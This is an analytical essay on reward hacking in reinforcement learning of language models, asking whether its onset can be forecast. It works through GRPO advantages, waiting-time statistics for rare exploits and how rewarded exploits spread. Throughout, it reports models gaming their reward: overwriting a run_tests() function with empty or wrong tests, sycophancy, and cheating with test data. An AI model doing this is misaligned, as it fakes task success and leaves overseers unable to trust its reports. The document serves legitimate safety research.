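# Rare exploit discovery and the limits of forecasting when reward hacking begins

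## Reward hacking, exploits and the meaning of onset

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns a high score during training without doing the task its designers intended. The score is a proxy for what the designers want, and training can reinforce behaviour that exploits flaws in it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists cases from the training of leading commercial models: sycophantic answers, using test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks, and code that overrides or bypasses its evaluator.

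Developers can rarely be sure that they have closed every such flaw. They would like to know when a model will start to exploit one, because that determines how long they can train and when they should look for exploitation. There is a simple argument that they cannot know this. If a model finds the exploit by luck and training then quickly makes it common, the curves that developers watch will look normal until the change is under way. Judging the argument requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and a clear definition of "start".

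Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A response, which many papers call a "rollout", is one sampled attempt at a task. A program, or sometimes a second model acting as judge, scores each response, and training pushes the policy towards higher-scoring responses. This score is the proxy reward, for instance a point for passing a given set of tests. The true reward is the score that would measure what the designers want, such as whether the code works for every valid input. Designers usually cannot compute the true reward during training, so they use the proxy instead.

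A loophole is a flaw in the proxy reward that lets bad responses score well. An exploit is a strategy that uses a loophole to gain proxy reward without true reward. The policy's propensity for an exploit is the probability that it produces the exploit in one response, which may be tiny at the start of training. The hack rate is the share of responses at a given training step that are exploits.

Wong and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, has the model answer each prompt several times, and scores every response with the proxy reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all responses to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage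 more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) state in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training strengthens a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. A group of responses that all earn the same reward also provides no learning signal, because every advantage in it is zero.

### A coding environment in which the model can overwrite its tests

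The main environment in Wong and colleagues' work is a small-scale example of all this. The policy is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, and the prompts are medium and hard programming problems from the coding practice site LeetCode. The training set has 992 problems, each of which the model failed at least once in 16 attempts. Before training, its success rate on them was 20%.

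Each prompt states that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but doesn't show this function or tell the model that it could write one. If a response contains a function of that name, the new definition replaces the environment's own, and the grader runs the model's tests instead of the real ones. An engineer could easily make this mistake. The same three researchers point out in an earlier account, *Steering RL Training* (2025), that loading the tests before running the model's code is enough to cause it.

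Code that compiles earns 0.5 and code that passes the tests earns a further 3.0, so a correct solution and a successful overwrite of the tests both earn 3.5. Suppose the policy answers a hard problem 16 times. Fifteen programs compile but fail the tests, and one replaces the tests with a function that does nothing. The average reward is then about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, which gives the exploit an advantage of +3.9 and each failure an advantage of −0.26. A correct solution in place of the exploit would also have received +3.9.

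Wong and colleagues count a response as reward hacking only if the code passes the model's own run_tests function but fails the real tests. They distinguish this from overwrites that fail even their own tests and from correct solutions that also overwrite the tests. The exploits took many forms, including test functions that consisted of a bare "return", printed values without checking them, or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong answer.

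Nobody prompted the model to cheat or fine-tuned it on examples of cheating. *Steering RL Training* reports that the untrained model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, the exploit had become dominant in every run without a countermeasure. After 200 steps, these models hacked on about 79% of new problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The new problems used different names for the test function, so the models had learned something more general than one fixed string. In the later experiments, which ran for 400 steps with 256 responses per step (16 responses to each of 16 prompts), the model hacked in all ten unmonitored runs, each with a different random seed.

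Wong and colleagues note some variability between seeds in when hacking emerged, but their seeds also shuffled the order of the problems, which mixes two sources of difference. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a cleaner measure, using the same model and environment with a somewhat broader definition of a hack. The study used eight training recipes, each of which fixed everything about a run except its random seed, including the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and the settings. The researchers ran each recipe ten times and split the ten runs at random into two sets of five. The median onset of one set differed from that of the other by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last. If five runs give a median onset at step 100, five more runs of the same recipe could plausibly give 80 or 120.

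The difficulty of the problems affected whether hacking began at all. On an easier set, where the model started at a 49% success rate, only 60% of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs hacked within 400 steps. Hacking also began 70 steps later on average, though this figure may combine runs with and without monitors. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference. If hacking were equally likely to take over at every step, two or three of the four runs that hadn't yet hacked should have done so in the second half. Four runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that hacking becomes less likely to take over as a model learns to solve its problems honestly.

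### Four moments and the thresholds between them

"Onset" could refer to any of four moments in such a run. The first is when the policy first samples an overwrite. The second is discovery, when a sampled exploit is first rewarded, which here means that an overwrite succeeds. The third is when exploits start becoming more common from batch to batch, and the fourth is when they make up most of what the model writes.

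These moments can be far apart. At a propensity of 0.09% and 256 responses per step, the first overwrite or attempted overwrite should occur within about five steps if the rate during training is similar to the rate before training. Exploits became dominant about 80 steps later. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit earned reward 234 to 804 times before it met their definition of onset.

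Even the point of discovery is not sharply defined. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests earns full reward, which reinforces overwriting even though no real exploit has occurred. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every true exploit from the training data, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs because the trainer still rewarded correct solutions that overwrote the tests.

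Wang, Hao, Hou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that comparing only the start and end of training confuses when a shortcut is obvious with when it first emerges. They recommend measuring the shortcut at a few widely spaced checkpoints, finding the stretch where it rises, and then inspecting that stretch closely.

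In its narrower, computable sense, onset is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold. Published thresholds vary considerably. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), use 2% of episodes (complete attempts at a task). Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use 25% of responses, and Deng and colleagues use 50%. Lyu and colleagues test the model on 200 outputs every ten steps and date onset to the first of two successive evaluations at which the hack rate is at least five percentage points above its starting level. Wong and colleagues instead call a run hacked once exploits outnumber correct responses.

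A hypothetical run shows how much the choice matters. Its hack rate stays at 0.09% until the first exploit earns a reward at step 30, then follows the S-shaped curve h(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 100)/10)), where t is the training step. Of the responses that are not exploits, 35% are correct.

| Moment or rule | Who uses it | Date in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| First overwrite sampled (it fails) | – | step 5 |
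| First exploit rewarded | – | step 30 |
| Hack rate of 2% | MacDiarmid and colleagues | step 62 |
| Rise of 5 points at two successive evaluations | Lyu and colleagues | step 80, known at step 90 |
| Hack rate of 25% | Beigi and colleagues | step 90 |
| More exploits than correct responses | Wong and colleagues | step 90 |
| Hack rate of 50% | Deng and colleagues | step 100 |

Thresholds like those in published work therefore give onsets 38 steps apart in the same run. On a curve of this shape, the distance between 2% and 50% is 3.9 divided by the growth rate, which is 0.1 per step here. If the exploit spread three times as fast, the gap would shrink to 13 steps and the choice of threshold would hardly matter. A later discovery would instead shift every onset by the same amount.

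Low thresholds are sensitive to noise. With 256 responses per step, reaching the 2% threshold takes six exploits. A run whose true hack rate stays at 1% would produce six or more in about one step out of twenty, so it would soon cross the threshold by chance. Requiring two successive evaluations above the threshold guards against this, but it means onset is detected later.

The measured onset of reward hacking depends on how a study labels hacks as well as on the threshold it sets. If a response solves the problem but also defines a test function weaker than the real one, Wong and colleagues count it as correct, while Deng and colleagues count it as a hack. The same run can therefore reach a given threshold earlier under Deng and colleagues' label, so comparing onset dates across studies requires checking both the label and the threshold.

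### The argument in premises

The case against forecasting onset runs as follows.

1. Discovery is a chance event, with a small probability in each response.
2. Once the trainer has rewarded an exploit, it spreads fast through the policy.
3. Nothing in the reward curves changes beforehand.
4. So nobody can forecast the date of onset from the reward curves.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument, but parts of it have been published. Lyu and colleagues give the condition behind the first premise, that the policy must sample a pattern and the judge must reward it. Deng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as discovering initially rare hacking behaviours and rapidly amplifying them, which covers the first two premises. They also explain that sampling more responses per prompt can make onset earlier because it gives the policy more chances to find the exploit.

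The argument depends on the second premise more than it may seem to. If exploits spread slowly, chance would still determine when one was discovered, but the hack rate would then climb slowly enough for an observer to extrapolate when the exploit would dominate. The argument is therefore strongest for discovery and weaker for the higher thresholds. In the invented run, the hack rate takes 38 steps to rise from 2% to 50%, which is the notice someone counting exploits would have. Watching only the average reward might give much less notice, since exploits and correct solutions are rewarded alike.

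The conclusion also applies only to predicting the date of onset from the reward curves of the run in question. A developer who has sampled the starting policy many thousands of times, or trained the same recipe ten times before, has evidence that those curves don't contain. A chance event can also have a well-known distribution. For example, physicists know an atom's half-life even though they cannot predict when it will decay.

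The overwritten tests are a weak example of the first premise. If a single lucky draw had determined when hacking began, onset should have varied widely across the first runs, but it fell between roughly step 80 and step 100 in all of them. A person reading transcripts would rarely find an exploit with a propensity of 0.09%, but a trainer that draws 256 responses per step would sample it about once every four steps on average, so most of the delay probably came after the first sample. The premise fits much rarer exploits better. With a propensity of one in a million, the same trainer would take about 3,900 steps on average to sample its first example, and only about one in ten 400-step runs would produce one.

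## The waiting time until a rare exploit is first rewarded

How long a run takes to find a one-in-a-million exploit depends on chance. A short calculation gives the odds by treating each response as a random draw with a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit that the proxy reward accepts.

The time of discovery is a first-passage time, meaning the first moment at which a changing quantity reaches a given level. The quantity is the number of exploits rewarded so far, and the level is one. The time of onset is also a first-passage time, because it is when the hack rate first reaches its threshold.

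The hazard is the chance that a run discovers the exploit in the next step, given that it hasn't yet. If the hazard is the same at every step, the wait is memoryless, so a run that has trained for 3,000 steps without discovering the exploit has the same expected remaining wait as a run that has just begun. Likewise, after twenty throws of a die without a six, the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six.

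### A constant chance at every step

Suppose the trainer samples N responses per step, the policy's propensity for the exploit is p, and the proxy accepts the exploit with probability a. A single response then has a chance pa of being a rewarded exploit and a chance 1 − pa of being anything else. If the responses are independent, the chance that T steps pass without a discovery is (1 − pa)^(NT). For small x, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x), so

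P(no discovery in T steps) ≈ e^(−λT), where λ = Npa.

The exposure λ is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The hazard is 1 − e^(−λ), which is almost equal to λ when λ is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses the same mathematics, taken from the statistics of waiting times, and notes that only a constant hazard makes a wait memoryless.

With N = 256, p = one in a million and a = 1, the exposure is 0.000256 per step and the mean wait, 1/λ, is roughly 3,900 steps, as mentioned earlier. The median is shorter, at about 2,700 steps, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. One run in twenty finds the exploit within 200 steps, and one in twenty takes more than 11,700.

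The later of those two figures is 58 times the earlier one. That ratio, ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), does not depend on λ, so a developer who measured the propensity more accurately would learn where the range lies but could not make it narrower.

Real runs are much shorter than 3,900 steps. A run of 300 steps, the length that Lyu and colleagues used, contains 76,800 responses and has a 7% chance of discovering the exploit. Ten such runs together have a 54% chance of at least one discovery, the same as a single run of 3,000 steps.

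| Propensity | Mean wait (steps) | 5th to 95th percentile | Discovery in one 300-step run | Discovery in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 2 to 117 | 99.95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 390 | 20 to 1,170 | 54% | 99.95% |
| 1 in a million | 3,900 | 200 to 11,700 | 7% | 54% |
| 1 in 10 million | 39,000 | 2,000 to 117,000 | 0.8% | 7% |

At one in 10,000, the model finds the exploit in almost every 300-step run, and at one in 10 million, in almost none. Discovery is a matter of luck only in the middle of the table. The bottom rows also show how a model could miss a loophole in a series of pilot runs and then find it in a longer run.

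EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* may describe cases from the bottom of the table. The group varied the task format, the mix of exploit types and the training settings, but models were still very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Such a prompt raises the propensity to exploit, so the result fits the waiting-time model. The result could also occur if the models found exploits early but the exploits spread slowly.

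Acceptance matters as much as propensity because λ depends on their product. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of their judges accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted a stock claim that the answer was correct on 90% of problems. For a policy with the same propensity to make that claim under both judges, the first reward for it would take at least 225 times as long on average with xVerify.

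An experiment in *Steering RL Training* allows a rough check of the formula. A monitor removed the correctness reward from any response it flagged as an exploit, but the experimenters had made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, so about one exploit in ten still earned the full reward. If the policy had kept its initial propensity of 0.09%, and if every attempt to overwrite the tests had worked, the exposure would have been about 0.023 and the mean wait 43 steps. Hacking took over in one of the three runs, and in that run the monitor missed a few exploits at around step 50.

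One run can't confirm a distribution, and the other two suggest that a first reward isn't always enough for hacking to take over. By the same arithmetic, each had a 99% chance of rewarding at least one exploit in its 200 steps, yet hacking didn't take over in either.

How much discovery adds to the uncertainty in onset depends on how many rewards an exploit needs before it spreads. If it needs k rewards and they arrive at a constant rate λ, the wait has a mean of k/λ and a standard deviation of √k/λ, so its relative spread is 1/√k. That is 100% for the first reward. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, which would give a spread of only 4% to 7%. The actual spread was probably larger, because the rate rises as training reinforces the exploit, which magnifies early luck. Even so, when onset takes hundreds of rewards, the date of the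 first one has little effect on when onset occurs.

Those exploits were common because Lyu and colleagues had planted them by fine-tuning the starting policy on examples. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories. If a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been just under 0.03, and the first reward would have come after about 36 steps on average. In an unplanted run of 300 steps, the policy produced five such responses and onset never occurred. Exploits this rare don't take long to discover, but in these runs they weren't frequent enough to take over.

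### A propensity that changes during training

Training changes the policy, so the propensity rarely stays at its initial value. If the exposure λ_t varies from step to step, the chance of no discovery by step T becomes exp(−Σλ_t), where the sum runs over all steps up to T.

The repair changes the forecast a lot. In the table below, every run starts with the same exposure as the worked example, and the exposure then changes at a steady rate.

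| Exposure during training | Discovery by step 300 | Median wait (steps) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7% | 2,700 | 200 to 11,700 |
| Doubles every 100 steps | 23% | 430 | 126 to 636 |
| Halves every 100 steps | 3% | none | 96% of runs never discover the exploit |

When the exposure keeps doubling, the 95th percentile of the waiting time is only five times the 5th, instead of 58 times. The first premise still holds because each discovery is a chance event, but the date is fairly predictable for anyone who knows the doubling time. When the exposure keeps halving, the sum of the hazards levels off at 0.037, and a run that gets through the first few hundred steps is probably safe from this exploit for good.

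A falling hazard can also make the wait less predictable. Security researchers face this with flaws in ordinary software, which attackers usually exploit early or not at all. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), and recommends values of k between 0.5 and 0.7. At k = 0.5, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of the hazard on day 1. The ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of the waiting time is 58^(1/k), which is about 3,400 at k = 0.5 and under 8 at k = 2, where the hazard rises in proportion to time.

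In experiments, propensities have both risen and fallen. Lyu and colleagues report that planted strings faded from the policy's output unless the judge accepted them. One would expect a useless behaviour to fade when it competes with rewarded ones, though planted habits may fade more easily than natural ones.

A behaviour can also become more common before anyone would call it hacking, because it happens to accompany good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence from runs where a judge gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Over the first 60 steps, the researchers measured an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, and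 hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Across all six runs where hacking occurred, it generally began later when the ratio was lower.

The explanation is plausible, but each setting had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck. In two other settings, the model never hacked. The researchers suspect that the behaviours were too rare and that the model needed more steps to find them. A single run without hacking can't show whether the policy needed more time or would never have found the exploit.

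An experiment by EleutherAI shows most clearly how much the rate can change, though it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI trained a 20-billion-parameter model on worked examples of exploits and measured how often it used exploits of other kinds. The rate was 0.029% at the first checkpoint and 61% at the last, about 2,100 times as high. Four types of exploit didn't appear in any sample before checkpoint 25. Training on exploits is an extreme way to raise a propensity, and ordinary training would presumably change it less. EleutherAI also suggests that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude below one divided by the number of responses in the run. In the notation used here, λT is then very small, but the inference is safe only if the rate stays low. Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with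 a higher initial hack rate can reach onset later, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the starting rate.

An observer's estimate of the hazard can fall even when the hazard is constant. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) contrasts a known constant hazard, which produces the exponential formula, with one that the observer is unsure about. Suppose a developer thinks that p is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. The chance of discovery in the next step, averaged over the three values, is 0.095%. After 300 steps without a discovery, the highest value looks less likely and the average drops to 0.061%, although p has not changed.

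The same effect appears when researchers pool different runs. Runs with high hazards drop out early, so those still clean at step 400 mostly had low hazards from the start. This is a second possible explanation for why hacking rarely began in the late steps of Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems. The remaining runs may have had an order of problems that made hacking less likely all along.

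Uncertainty about p also means that ten runs can't be treated as independent. With the three values above, a 300-step run has a 21% chance of discovering the exploit on average. If ten such runs were independent, the chance of at least one discovery would be 90%. It is actually 54%, because all ten runs start from the same policy and share the same unknown p. If p is one in 10 million, all ten will probably miss the exploit.

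### Several exploits in competition

Most environments probably have more than one loophole. If exploits occur independently with exposures λ₁, λ₂ and so on, their hazards add, a property that *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a study of compromised websites, calls extremely useful. The wait until the first rewarded exploit is again exponential, with rate Σλ. The chance that exploit i comes first is λᵢ/Σλ.

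If there are 100 different exploits, each with a propensity of one in a million, a 300-step run has only a 7% chance of finding a particular one but a 99.95% chance of finding at least one. The first discovery comes after 39 steps on average. A developer could be very confident that the run will discover an exploit but would have only a 1% chance of predicting which one it will find first.

It is also possible to predict which exploit will come first but not when. If there are only two exploits, with propensities of nine in 10 million and one in 10 million, the more common one will come first 90% of the time. The date is still as uncertain as in the original example, because the propensities still add up to one in a million.

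How uncertain it seems which exploit will be rewarded first depends partly on how finely someone divides the exploits. For example, the various ways of overwriting the tests have a fairly high propensity when counted as one exploit, but if they are counted separately, each is rarer and their order is harder to predict. The total hazard also includes exploits that nobody has thought of, so a sum over known loopholes is a lower bound.

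The rule λᵢ/Σλ gives the probability that exploit i is the first to earn a reward. If exploits need many rewards before they spread, the most common exploit is more likely to spread first than this rule implies. For example, if two exploits have constant exposures and one exposure is twice the other, the more common exploit is the first to earn one reward 67% of the time, ten rewards 94% of the time, and a hundred rewards almost always.

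Lyu and colleagues' results look like a race decided by many rewards rather than one. They fitted a statistical model to the 33 main runs with planted patterns, where the event was the first pattern reaching onset. Each 2.7-fold increase in a pattern's exposure multiplied its hazard by 10.5 (interval 5.1 to 58.8). If a single reward decided the race, the factor would be 2.7. The estimate rests on only 12 events, but even the bottom of the interval is well above 2.7. For exploits this common, luck has much less effect on which one wins than the simple rule implies, but it does not average out for exploits that a run samples only once or twice.

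### Uneven prompts and repeated samples

The formula also assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. Deng and colleagues avoid this assumption in their simulator, which keeps a separate set of probabilities for each training prompt.

Suppose that a training set has 100,000 prompts and that the policy can produce the exploit on just one of them, with a probability of 10% per response. The average propensity is still one in a million. If each training step samples 16 responses to each of 16 randomly chosen prompts, the vulnerable prompt comes up once every 6,250 steps on average. When it does, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. The mean wait is therefore about 7,700 steps, almost twice the 3,900 of the uniform case.

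The wait is longer because the 16 responses to each prompt partly duplicate one another. When the exploit appears at all, it appears about twice on average, and the second appearance doesn't make discovery any earlier. Sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts, which keeps the total at 256, would shorten the mean wait to about 5,500 steps. Two trainers with the same N and the same average propensity can therefore have quite different waits.

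If the trainer works through the prompts in a fixed order instead, the hazard is zero until the vulnerable prompt comes up and 81% when it does. Someone who knew which prompt was vulnerable could predict the likely date of discovery from the training schedule. To someone who didn't know, the discovery would look like pure chance if the prompts were reshuffled for every seed. Some of the luck described in the first premise may therefore be ignorance about which prompts are vulnerable, which a developer could reduce by sampling the prompts before training.

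### Why averaging over runs hides the jumps

Researchers often plot the average hack rate over several runs, which can make hacking seem to begin gradually even when it begins abruptly in each run. If many runs have a propensity of one in 100,000, and each run's hack rate jumps from zero to 80% within a few steps of discovery, then 23% of the runs have jumped by step 100, 40% by step 200 and 54% by step 300. The average hack rate at those steps is 18%, 32% and 43%.

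At step 200, every run had a hack rate of either zero or 80%, and no run ever had a rate of 32%. The averaged curve climbs smoothly, which can make the problem look predictable from step 100, but someone watching one of the clean runs would have had nothing to extrapolate from.

*Steering RL Training* gives a real example on a small scale. With the monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, the final hack rate averaged 15% over three runs, but hacking had taken over only one of them. If the other two were near zero, that run must have been at about 45%. This fits the pattern the paper reports, in which most runs with a countermeasure either stayed clean or reached hack rates of 40% to 60%.

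Research on how capabilities emerge provides an analogy, and it uses far more training runs than anyone has devoted to reward hacking. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on addition, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on sums longer than those in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could do the longer sums and models that mostly couldn't. For a single seed, accuracy often jumped between one model size and the next. The average over all seeds rose more smoothly because size mainly changed the share of runs in the successful cluster.

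A scoring rule that gives no credit for near misses could create such clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The two clusters remained. They also reset the last layers of a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. The copies again split into two groups, with some learning to answer in the required format and others scoring close to zero.

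This is only an analogy. Zhao and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, or models trained on different mixtures of data, whereas the waiting-time model concerns successive steps of one run. Their models also learned from examples and did not have to find a rewarded strategy by chance. The statistical point still applies, since an average can be smooth even when every individual run changes abruptly. But in a test of English grammar, their average itself jumped from near zero to about 80% at one particular mixture of training data.

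Hacking does not start suddenly in every run. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) found that hacking rose gradually in 67% of cases, began suddenly in 24% and was intermittent in 9%. Sudden onsets were more common with A3C, at 34%, an algorithm the study describes as exploring aggressively. A gradual rise is consistent with the waiting-time model, which concerns only the first reward, but it means that a smooth average across runs may sometimes match the individual runs. Plotting each run separately shows whether it does.

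Averages of onset dates need similar care, because many runs end before any hacking begins. If a run is still clean when it ends at step 300, we know only that its wait was longer than 300 steps. Deng and colleagues assign such runs the last step of training as their onset. This doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the runs have hacked. In the one-in-a-million example, however, it would give a mean wait of about 290 steps, when the correct mean is about 3,900. Averaging only the 7% of runs that discovered the exploit would give about 150. The correct mean is the total number of clean steps across all runs divided by the number of discoveries.

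## How a rewarded exploit spreads through the policy

The waiting-time model covers only the period until an exploit earns its first reward. If the second premise is right and the exploit then spreads fast, reward hacking begins soon after discovery, and its start date is as random as the discovery date. The more rewards an exploit needs before it spreads, the weaker this argument becomes.

### What a single reward is worth

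Under GRPO, the value of a reward depends on how the other responses to the same prompt did. Take a group of eight responses in which a share q earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of each rewarded response as

A = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The average reward is q, so a rewarded response scores 1 − q above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), gives the formula. The standard deviation here divides by one less than the group size, while the earlier example with 16 responses used the full group size, which makes advantages slightly larger.

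| Rewarded responses out of 8 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each unrewarded response | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 3.74 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 | 3.24 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

An exploit among seven failures gets an advantage of about 2.5, while one that shares its group with five other successes gets about 0.5. A group with a single success has two-thirds of the maximum total push (last column). The groups in the first and last rows provide no learning signal.

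Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same weighting for very large groups, where a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) at success rate p. GRPO therefore reinforces each success more than it penalises each failure when p is below one half, and less when p is above one half. Mroueh writes about correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same for any response that earns the reward.

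The formula implies that exploits should spread more easily on hard problems, where few other responses succeed. Lyu and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of runs, one on hard problems and one on easy problems. At the start of training, their vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to the hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to the easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. An exploit took over only on the hard problems in seven of the twelve pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

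### Growth by a constant factor

A large advantage makes an exploit more probable, so the policy samples it more often and the trainer rewards it more often. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, work out this feedback for the simplest possible policy, which chooses between two actions. If p is the probability of the better-paid action, its average change per step is roughly

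αp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂),

where α is the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and R₁ and R₂ are the average rewards of the two actions.

As an illustration, let one action stand for the exploit and the other for everything else the model might write, and let r = α(R₁ − R₂) stay constant. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), which multiply by e^r at every step. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore rises by r per step. From a starting propensity p₀, the hack rate reaches 50% after

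t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/r steps.

With r = 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in a thousand takes 69 steps to spread, and one that starts at one in a million takes 138. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the time it takes to spread, but makes the wait for the first reward a thousand times as long. If real training followed this rule, the second premise would hold for even the rarest exploits.

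Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation also has a random term, because the rewards vary. They compare the process to evolution, in which selection spreads a favourable gene while its frequency also fluctuates by chance.

The constant rate comes from the choice of algorithm, the natural policy gradient, which corrects each update for the way the policy's parameters represent probabilities. With an ordinary gradient, the log-odds of an action in a two-action policy rise in proportion to p(1 − p), so they rise about 250 times more slowly when the action's probability is one in a thousand than when it is one half. The same difficulty appears in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which proves that ordinary gradients reach the best action but uses a bound that becomes weak when that action's probability is very small. Dividing by the standard deviation of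 the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces the factor of 250 to about 16.

Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO gives the opposite result. Each iteration finds the exact best policy, subject to a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. The first iteration adds about 1/(β√(p(1 − p))) to the log-odds, which is about 16 times as much when the success rate p is one in a thousand as when it is one half. But this assumes that the trainer knows the exact success rate, however small, whereas a real trainer has to estimate it from a batch of samples. Theory alone therefore leaves open whether a rare exploit spreads more slowly than a common one, at the same pace, or faster.

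### Planted words in a story about a forest

Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, tested this directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company asked the small language model Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The word is a convenient stand-in for an exploit because a program can check for it without any judgement. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

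| Planted word | Share of stories with the word before training | Expected number in the first batch | Steps to reach 50% | Steps per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 16 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 7.8 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 8.2 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – |

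The first, second and fourth columns come from Prime Intellect, and the other two are calculated from them. If the odds grew by a constant factor per step, the last column would be the same for every word. It is nearly the same for "midnight" and "forgotten", whose odds rose by about a quarter at each step (r ≈ 0.23). The odds grew more slowly for words expected less than once per batch, and "Tuesday" took almost four times as many steps per unit of log-odds as the common words. At the common words' rate, "Tuesday" would have reached 47.7% by about step 28.

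Prime Intellect describes an early "search" phase that takes up most of the time for rare words. Most of this delay came after the first reward, while the word was still too rare to appear in every batch. If "Tuesday" appears in one story in 640, it should first appear after five steps on average with batches of 128 stories, and within 15 steps in 95% of runs.

The starting rates are rough. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories in a sample of 640, with counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 for the five rarest words. This suggests that the sample was 640 stories, though Prime Intellect doesn't give its size. If so, the baseline for "Tuesday" came from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. "Copper" and "ocean" would differ by only one story, so their nearly equal times are unsurprising. However, sampling error can't reconcile these results with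 constant growth. For "Tuesday" to take 100 steps at the common words' rate, it would have had to start below one in a billion, and a word that rare would almost certainly not have appeared in 640 stories.

In a simple alternative model, a rare word's odds grow by a fixed percentage per reward, and a common word's odds grow by a fixed percentage per step. For example, each reward might add 0.05 to the word's log-odds, up to a maximum of 0.23 per step.

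| Planted word | Steps observed | Steps at a constant rate | Steps with a gain per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | just over 100, probably | 28 | 110 |
| Copper | 45 | 25 | 60 |
| Ocean | 44 | 23 | 44 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The second rule fits much better, but it has two adjustable numbers and only five runs to match, so the fit shows only that the explanation is possible. Rarity may not be the only reason "Tuesday" spread slowly. Rewarding it changed the kind of story the model wrote. Nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points, including "iron", up 20 points, and "seven", up 12. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key fits easily into a forest story. A model may need more practice to write a good story that mentions Tuesday.

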